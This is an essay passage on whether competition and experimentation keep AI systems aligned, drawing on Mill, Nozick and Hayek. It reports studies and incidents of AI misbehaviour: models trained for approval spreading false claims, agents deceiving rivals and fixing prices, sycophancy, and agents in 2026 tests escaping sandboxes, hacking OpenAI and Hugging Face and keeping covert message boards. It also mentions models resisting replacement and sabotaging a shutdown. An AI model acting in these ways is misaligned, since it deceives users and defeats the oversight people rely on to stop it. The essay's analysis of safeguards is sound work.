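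Suppose first that each courtroom model ignores the other. The prosecution model provides no information, because a judge who knows only the odds will convict anyway. The defence model outputs "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent, and also half the time when he is guilty. A judge who sees "innocent" then thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, and in the example she acquits in that case. Her average score is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

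This can't last once the models take account of each other. The prosecution model scores 2/3 and could score 4/3 by telling the judge everything. More generally, whenever the judge scores less than 2, the two models' scores also add up to less than 2, so at least one of them would score higher by telling the judge everything.

If the match is off by ε, the user's expected score in every equilibrium is at least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mismatch of 0.05 lowers her expected score by at most 0.1. One version of the theorem assumes that she consults all the models and that a perfectly aligned model could tell her which action is best. In another version, she tries all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best, and the theorem doesn't need the assumption about the best action.

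Tests of whether real models come close to meeting the condition have so far been simple. In one, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios as an everyday person might, and its ratings stood in for the user's. A hundred rewordings of the same instructions stood in for imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted average of the hundred had about 52% less squared error than the best single model. With real people's film ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%. A plain average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single model. The user doesn't need to know the right weights, though, because only the proof uses them.

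Collina and colleagues also simulated the game with up to six models. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second model helped considerably. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also reports that competition did not always help when the condition failed.

### Biases that don't cancel

The condition can fail when all the models share a bias. Collina and colleagues imagine medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours its sponsor's drugs, and since one company's sale is another's loss, these preferences cancel out. But if every sponsor also wants doctors to prescribe more drugs in general, every weighted average of the models is biased towards prescribing, and competition may not remove that bias. Chatbot companies similarly share an interest in people spending more time with chatbots.

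The models' faults might instead be random errors by developers who are all trying to serve the user. In that case more models help, but it may take many. By Collina and colleagues' formula, about 415 models would be enough to be 95% sure of a mismatch no greater than 0.1, given ten possible actions and ten possible states of the facts. This result assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely when developers train on much the same text and on one another's output.

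Competition seems to preserve some differences. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) finds, using public rankings and usage data, that developers improve most in the categories where they lag behind but keep particular strengths, while people's use of models becomes more diverse. But these are differences in what models are good at, and a model that is better at law could be just as sycophantic as one that is better at chemistry.

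In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show that a similar guarantee can hold for every user, even when users differ, if developers tailor their models to each one. If each developer gives all its users the same model, then in some equilibria no user learns anything useful from the models. A developer may withhold information from all its users because it dislikes what some of them would do with it.

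Both papers assume that the user already knows what she wants, that her aims stay the same whatever the models tell her, that she draws the right conclusions from what she hears, and that she makes the final decision. The theorems therefore concern how well competition serves given aims, and can't show that it improves anyone's aims. Hayek also judged competition by how well it serves given aims. The papers' assumptions also make the user a far better judge than most of us are. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and want future work to drop the more implausible assumptions about users and developers.

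### Training models to win an audience

A user who always draws the right conclusions is hard to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when the audience can't check what it hears.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract readers. In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronics product and wrote two pitches for it. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different biographies, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The other two tasks worked the same way, but the election task started from a candidate's biography and the readership task from a news article.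 GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about new products, candidates and events for false or harmful content.

The table gives results for the second version of the training. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

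| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across both versions of the training and all five measures, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models were told to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

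The most striking percentages in the paper describe rather small changes. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48. The 14% rise in misrepresentation for Llama amounts to three more pitches in a thousand, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. In the abstract, this rise appears beside a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other version of the training. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation as they became more popular.

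The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education and income instead of by life story. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased, by 18% and 19% on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they saw only the descriptions and couldn't check whether the watch case really was silicone. Actual customers would see the product, and if it didn't match the description, some would return it and warn others. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims in this way. That should work fairly well for watch cases, but much less well for a campaign promise or a pill meant to prevent heart disease in twenty years.

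So competition for approval can make false claims more common when the judges can't check them, even if none of the judges wants to be deceived. In the Price equation, the covariance between honesty and copying can become negative even though the audience does all the choosing.

More recent models sometimes deceive their rivals without being trained to win. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in year-long simulations. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day and had instructions to run its business profitably. The instructions did not mention honesty. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water.

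Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. False claims were the most common. More capable models were no worse than weaker ones. The odds that an agent's email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the agent had received a misaligned email, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low.

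These are correlations, and although the study compared the profits of competing agents with those of agents that ran a business alone, it didn't compare their emails. So it isn't clear how much of the deception was due to competition. Still, the link between deception and scarcity is a bad sign for Hanson's proposal, under which AI systems would always be close to bankruptcy.

### An update that users liked

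In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake in unusual detail. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the full release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.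 Three days after the release, it began restoring the previous version.

This was a good experiment in some respects, because users tried the new version and the company could compare it with the old one and act on what they preferred. But a thumbs-up records only that an answer pleased someone at the time. A man whose chatbot agrees that he should quit his job may give the answer a thumbs-up and regret quitting months later, and the rating will stay the same. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery, and it corrected the mistake by that standard, which the trial had not measured.

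Recent studies complicate two conclusions that this might suggest: that users want flattery, and that competition will supply more and more of it.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at different stages of training in three families of open models. Developers train a model first on a huge amount of text, then on example conversations, and finally on preferences between pairs of answers. After the second stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after the third. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences are.

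That doesn't fully rule out users' approval as a cause. Developers often train new models on example conversations from existing ones, so a new model could inherit sycophancy by distillation from a model that had learned it from users' approval. Removing the thumbs-up signal from the new model's training would not prevent this.

Sycophancy is widespread. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of eleven models which found that they protected the user's self-image more than people do, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party was asking.

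However, people do not seem to want ever more sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. The discussions nevertheless brought participants' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because the chatbot also told them useful things they had not considered. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the discussions to push choices further apart.

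When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also compared 54 other models from eight companies and saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

The experiment suggests that current models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, competition should keep flattery near that level instead of increasing it forever. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the level is good for anyone. The experiment also used short conversations about set tasks, and flattery may affect a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night for a year quite differently.

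### AI models as judges of AI models

Developers need to compare far more answers than people can read, so they increasingly use AI models as judges. El and Zou's simulated customers were judges of this kind. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the known faults of AI judges. Their verdicts can depend on the order, length or tone of the answers, and they tend to favour their own output over other models' output.

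This last bias, called self-preference, is difficult to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may be the best model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, therefore compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank a panel of other models gives the same answer. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, but it still ranked them higher than the panel did.

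The bias was present when the judges couldn't see the authors' names, and it fell by about 8% when the researchers showed them the names. It therefore seems to reflect loyalty less than a preference for a certain kind of answer, which the judge and the author share because they are the same model. Removing the detailed scoring guide didn't weaken the bias.

Some apparent self-preference may be error. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also fail to spot the same kind of mistake in another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answer with how strongly it favours a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

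Studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models from their own family, and even unrelated models that work in a similar way. Such small biases could have large effects if developers used the verdicts to decide which models to copy. For example, two equally good families might start out equally common, with a judge from one of them picking its own family in 55% of contests. If each family's share grew in proportion to its wins, the judge's family would be more than seven times as common as the other after ten rounds.

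Using judges from several model families helps, but only against biases that the families don't share. Li and colleagues hid the agents' identities from the model that classified their emails, then repeated the analysis with judges from two other families and got similar results. If every available judge overrated confident answers, adding another would make the error look like a consensus instead of correcting it.

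### How much people still steer

People still direct most of the work of building new models, though AI does a growing share of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how much coding agents were speeding up the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development.

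Google DeepMind reported something similar in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Such figures measure work better than judgement. An engineer who approves forty changes in a morning may be counted as steering all of them after thinking about only three. But researchers could hand over all the coding and still decide what the next model should value. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in October 2026 that some models had reasoned about how their behaviour in training would shape later models.

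If people did much less of the work, they might also lose some influence over institutions outside the laboratories. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets, states and cultures serve people partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers to make things and customers with wages to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A culture needs people to learn its stories and customs and pass them on, so a culture that ruins its followers' lives has trouble lasting.

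If AI systems could do all these jobs, the institutions could carry on with much less reason to care how people were doing. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or even being hostile. An employer would replace its clerks to save money, a ministry would automate benefit claims to shorten the queue, and each decision might be sensible by itself. The institutions might not correct one another, because companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the governments that were supposed to regulate them.

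The argument is relevant to all the evidence about approval, because a company has to care about its users' approval only while it needs them. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to listen when people complained about a flattering chatbot. The same complaints would have less influence if most of its revenue came from other AI systems. Complaints from the coffee pickers in Alexander's example would also have less influence once a robot could do their job.

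Institutions sometimes look after people they don't need. Rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and partly because most other people think it is right. The evidence from oil wealth is mixed. Governments that live on oil revenue and hardly tax their citizens are often less answerable to them, which fits the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rights that people have already secured can apparently survive when the state comes to depend less on those people, although Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything besides revenue.

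*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people who lost their jobs would keep their votes for some time and might well use them to slow the change. Kulveit and colleagues don't regard the loss of power as inevitable either. They want people to moderate the growth of AI's influence and find ways to strengthen their own, which will be easier while companies and governments still depend on people.

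## Harm, exit and reversibility

While companies and governments still depend on people, people can decide which experiments with AI to allow. The liberal arguments don't support every such experiment. Mill defended experiments of living only when people made them "at their own risk and peril" and "short of injury to others". He thought society could restrain people whose acts harmed others without good reason, and in serious cases had to.

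### Three cases under Mill's rule

Suppose a company sells adults a chatbot that presents ambition as a mistake and encourages them to want less, and the company discloses this before they pay. Mill would probably allow it. A subscriber who turns down a promotion bears most of the loss herself. Her family will have less money, but Mill tolerated such indirect effects unless someone neglected a definite duty, such as supporting her children. He would object if the company hid the chatbot's outlook or sold it to twelve-year-olds. A newer problem is that other developers might train their models on the chatbot's answers, which could spread its outlook to people who never subscribed.

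Suppose a laboratory runs a closed society of AI agents with strange customs. This could injure outsiders if the society doesn't stay closed. The effect on the agents is harder to assess. If nothing can go well or badly for them, this is an ordinary computer experiment. If they can suffer, Mill's rule counts against it, because the researchers chose the risks and the agents bear them. The agents couldn't have volunteered, since they didn't exist until the experiment began. Children don't agree to be born either, but their parents aren't allowed to end their lives, whereas the researchers could delete the agents once they had their results.

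The third case is a lineage that copies itself and spends what it earns on computing power and land for more copies. Mill's rule plainly forbids it to steal them. If it pays the market price, the answer is less clear, because Mill didn't count losing a fair competition as an injury. Say a farmer rents a hectare for £300 a year and the lineage offers the owner £3,000 to cover it with solar panels. The owner gains, the farmer finds another field, and nobody has cheated anyone. But after enough of these leases, no fields are left to farm, and people who never dealt with the lineage can't afford bread.

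In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended very strong property rights, but he denied that anyone may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. He also denied that anyone may buy up all the drinkable water to do the same. So even a libertarian can object to a lineage that buys nearly all the farmland, one fair deal at a time. This protection is rather weak, though, because Nozick asks only whether people end up worse off than if the resource had stayed open for everyone to use. A lineage might pass that test by handing out cheap food.

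### Nozick's framework for utopia

The last part of Nozick's book extends the case for experiments from single lives to whole communities. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha, and finds it incredible that one society would be best for all of them. He therefore argues that utopia should be "a framework for utopias", in which anyone may found a community on any plan, try to persuade others to join, and leave if it disappoints them. A community may be very strict, for example by restricting its members' reading or making them share all their income, provided that they joined voluntarily and can leave.

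Nozick thinks the framework would be useful even if one kind of society were best for everybody, because someone would still have to find out what it was like. He compares design devices with filter devices. With a design device, people work out a single plan for the best society and build it. A filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates most of them. A designer has to know what the best society looks like, whereas someone who makes a filter needs to know only some of the things it should reject. The result depends on both the filter and the candidates.

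In Nozick's framework, the filter consists of people leaving communities they dislike. As communities improve, their members become harder to please, and founders get better ideas from the communities that have lasted. People can also retry an idea that failed a century ago, which biological evolution can't easily do with a lost mutation. Nozick doubts that anyone could write down the filter's rules in advance and let a machine apply them, because people often recognise an exception only when they meet it. His argument thus relies on the people who live in the communities to evaluate them.

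Nozick admits that real life would fall short of the imaginary world from which he derives the framework, where communities affect one another only by attracting each other's members. Real communities quarrel and invade one another, moving between them is expensive, and some would keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore wants a central authority to prevent invasions, settle disputes and enforce the right to leave. He leaves much unsettled, including how to control this authority and what a person owes a community that paid for her education if she leaves.

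### Who could leave what

Leaving is easy at present, since a customer who dislikes a chatbot can cancel the subscription. But suppose ten AI lineages come to own nearly all the land and computing power, and each governs its own territory. A woman who dislikes the rules in one territory can move to another, if she is admitted. She can't found an eleventh, because there is nowhere to put it. If all ten lineages have replaced their parks with solar panels, her moves will never reveal that she would have liked a park. Her moves also won't put much pressure on the lineages. Nozick's communities have to keep their members, but these lineages may have no use for human residents and lose nothing when one leaves.

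Exit would also work differently for AI systems. A system could leave by sending a copy of itself elsewhere while the original stayed behind. Even if 999 of a community's 1,000 members left entirely, the community could restore its numbers in an afternoon by copying the one member who wanted to stay. Nozick's filter relies on bad communities shrinking as members leave, so it would fail for a community that replaced its members this way.

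In Nozick's imaginary world, each person invents a society together with its inhabitants, who may then leave for societies of their own invention. But nobody may invent inhabitants who are bound to want to live there, or to do whatever a particular person says. Without this restriction, their staying would mean nothing. Developers can do what the restriction forbids by training AI systems to prefer the place they are in.

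Nozick also believed that a free society would let a man sell himself into slavery, though nobody could make that choice for someone else. If everyone sold themselves, he said, the framework would start working again when the next generation came of age. A lineage of copies might never have such a generation, because each copy would begin with the original's wants and possibly its contracts, depending on whether it counts as the same individual.

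### Trials with simulated societies

Nozick thought people had to try ideas out in practice, "not merely simulated on a computer". This distinction is blurry for AI agents, since they could only live in a society on a computer. Researchers have built quite a few such societies. In an early example, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which a gift was worth more to the receiver than to the giver. The higher-scoring half of each generation survived, and newcomers could learn from the survivors' strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did much better than societies of GPT-4o agents. Both models are long out of date. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) also objects that simulations have mostly studied short-term coordination or dealings between pairs.

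In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared rules that agents made for themselves with rules that came from outside. They ran 180 simulations, each with six agents based on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some groups had no rules, and others proposed rules and voted on them every ten turns. The rest had to follow rules that an evolutionary search had found beforehand by testing many sets. An overseer regularly removed the agent that was doing worst.

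In one of the three games, each agent receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by a number *m* and divide it equally. If *m* is 1.5 and all six agents put in everything, each gets 15 tokens back. But an agent gets back only a quarter of a token for each one it puts in, so it would do better to keep its tokens and still take a share of what the others contribute. The evolved rules required agents to contribute all ten tokens and to pay to punish anyone who didn't. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.38 for groups that voted on their own rules.

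Niranjani and colleagues then lowered *m* to 0.75, so that if everyone contributed ten tokens, each got back 7.5. The voting agents could see the new multiplier, and their groups scored 0.54. Groups under the evolved rules, which still required full contributions, scored 0.48, worse than with no rules.

This is a problem for Hayek's trust in rules that have survived a long selection. Selection can fit a rule so closely to one set of circumstances that it becomes the worst available when they change, and here the agents living under the rule had the information to see that it had. However, the evolved rules included paying to punish other agents, which no voting group proposed in thirty runs across the three games. Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to make rules that punish their own members. The reluctance can't have been total, because one of the voted rules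 they quote is a 5% penalty for contributing too little.

The researchers in this experiment measured success as 0.5 times productivity plus 0.3 times survival, minus 0.2 times a measure of harm. The agents had no say in these weights and couldn't leave for another group. So the study shows which rules served an end the researchers chose, in a very small world.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built something closer to Nozick's communities. They ran five worlds continuously for 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each populated one world, and a mixture of models populated the fifth. Each world had more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents could propose laws. Laws needed 70% of the vote to pass and could have permanent effects, such as deleting an agent.

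The worlds began with the same roles and rules, but one ended in stable government by discussion and another in the collapse of its entire population. The researchers, who work for the company that built the platform, decided what counted as stability or collapse. Each model had only one world, so chance may explain some of the differences.

Akkil and colleagues also found that agents behaved differently in the mixed world than among copies of their own model. If that holds generally, a trial that keeps each lineage in a separate community can't show what will happen when the communities meet. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that agents who all cooperate may not share a norm, so researchers need to measure what the agents expect of one another as well as how they behave.

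### Agents that got out of their tests

These trials count as harmless to outsiders only if the agents stay inside them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards in July 2026 when the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, the model repository.

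In May, agents that should have been working separately began leaving one another messages. Some staff noticed part of this, but the people who dealt with a security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had a new message board, and some stopped working on their own tasks to work for the group. On 20 July, about ten weeks after the first message, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A lineage that doubled every week would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

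Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different cause. In six of the 141,006 test runs that the company reviewed, its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real. The newest one stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

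At that rate, a million runs would include about forty such intrusions. The rate should be lower for a society of agents that trades virtual timber, since the models in the companies' own tests had instructions to break into something. Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents in a British safety evaluation had also taken unauthorised actions online.

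These experiments failed Mill's standard because Hugging Face and the other organisations had not agreed to bear the risk. OpenAI was at least able to end its experiment. It stopped the tests, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, and tightened its controls. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and the warning is useful because the company can still change course.

### Central control and discovery

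People draw opposite lessons from such cases. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is a prominent defender of decentralised development. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon debate whether anyone can or should steer AI, and how dangerous concentrated power would be. The case for decentralisation follows from the premise that nobody knows what is best, since a single authority could forbid the experiments that would reveal its mistakes. An authority strong enough to stop everyone else's AI would also be dangerous.

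Nozick made a similar argument about genetic engineering. He preferred a "genetic supermarket", in which parents choose their children's traits within moral limits, because no central authority would then decide what future people should be like. Hanson takes the same side when he complains about laws that tie AI to human culture.

Those who want limits reply that nobody can use what they learn from an experiment that nobody can stop. A company that finds its medical assistant giving bad advice can withdraw it, unless the company has published the weights, because strangers all over the world will then have copies that it can't recall.

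This reply is too strong as a general rule. In 1859, a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits so he could shoot them. They overran much of the continent, and nobody has been able to get rid of them. Other countries could still learn from this to be careful about what they let in, but if a lineage spread everywhere, nobody would be left to benefit from the warning.

Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that no company working in secret will solve AI safety. He wants every defender to have broad access to AI. His side can add that these agents escaped from tests run by leading companies, not hobbyists, and that one of the companies missed the signs for weeks. The other side can answer that OpenAI could quarantine its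 model because it held the only copies, and that it couldn't have quarantined a model anyone could download. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach comparable abilities soon, which strengthens the case for giving defenders good tools but also makes it more worrying that no one can shut such models down.

The two sides are partly defending different things, since one wants many independent people to be able to try things and the other wants somebody to be able to stop them. A society can have both. Nozick's framework, for example, has many communities and an authority to prevent invasions. Buterin has himself suggested, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. The mechanism would work on all large AI machines or none, so that nobody could use it against a single rival. *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises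 Alex Chalmers's argument for "bounded decentralisation" with explicit constitutional guardrails. Chalmers warns against assuming that more voices automatically mean more freedom.

### Trials that people can stop

A bounded trial could, like Popper's reforms, change one thing and leave a way back. For example, one hospital out of twelve in a region might try a lineage of assistants that are unusually blunt when giving patients news. The hospital runs at most 200 copies for six months, on machines it controls, and the trial ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Any patient can ask for the old assistant. Before the trial starts, the staff switch off all the assistants for a day to make sure they can still do the work themselves.

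The off switch has to be somewhere the lineage can't tamper with it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites research in which models resisted replacement and sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model. A second copy of the assistant would therefore be a poor choice to guard the switch.

The trial also needs several independent judges, such as a panel of patients, doctors from another hospital and an auditor whom the developer doesn't pay. Suppose each would recognise a harmful lineage 80% of the time and wrongly condemn a good one 10% of the time. If any one of the three can end the trial, they will stop about 99% of harmful lineages but also 27% of good ones. If two have to agree, the figures are about 90% and 3%. These figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. So it makes sense to let a single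 judge stop an experiment whose harm would be permanent, and to require two when the hospital could easily undo the damage. In the OpenAI case, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, provided some independent judgement by publishing their own report on the models' behaviour, although the harm had already happened.

If the trial goes well, each of the other eleven hospitals decides for itself whether to adopt the assistants. Developers would need permission to train other models on the assistants' answers, since that also spreads the lineage. These rules keep the spread voluntary, as Mill wanted, but they don't protect people outside the hospitals. A separate judge would need to consider those people's interests.

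All these limits reduce what anyone can learn. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (2025) argues that modelling a society requires agents and their surroundings to keep changing together, without a fixed end. Short trials can still catch some failures. The five worlds of Akkil and colleagues visibly diverged within the first week, and one extra test with a different multiplier exposed the weakness of the evolved rules. But it might take twenty years to find out whether patients who grew up with blunt assistants had become braver or had stopped going to the doctor. The region could extend the trial in stages, keeping a few hospitals on the old system for comparison.

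Some experiments can't be run on a small scale. A trial on one island wouldn't show what happens when AI lineages own nearly all the land, because the islanders could still buy food from elsewhere or move away. At full scale, people could do neither, and no one could reverse the experiment without the lineages' agreement.
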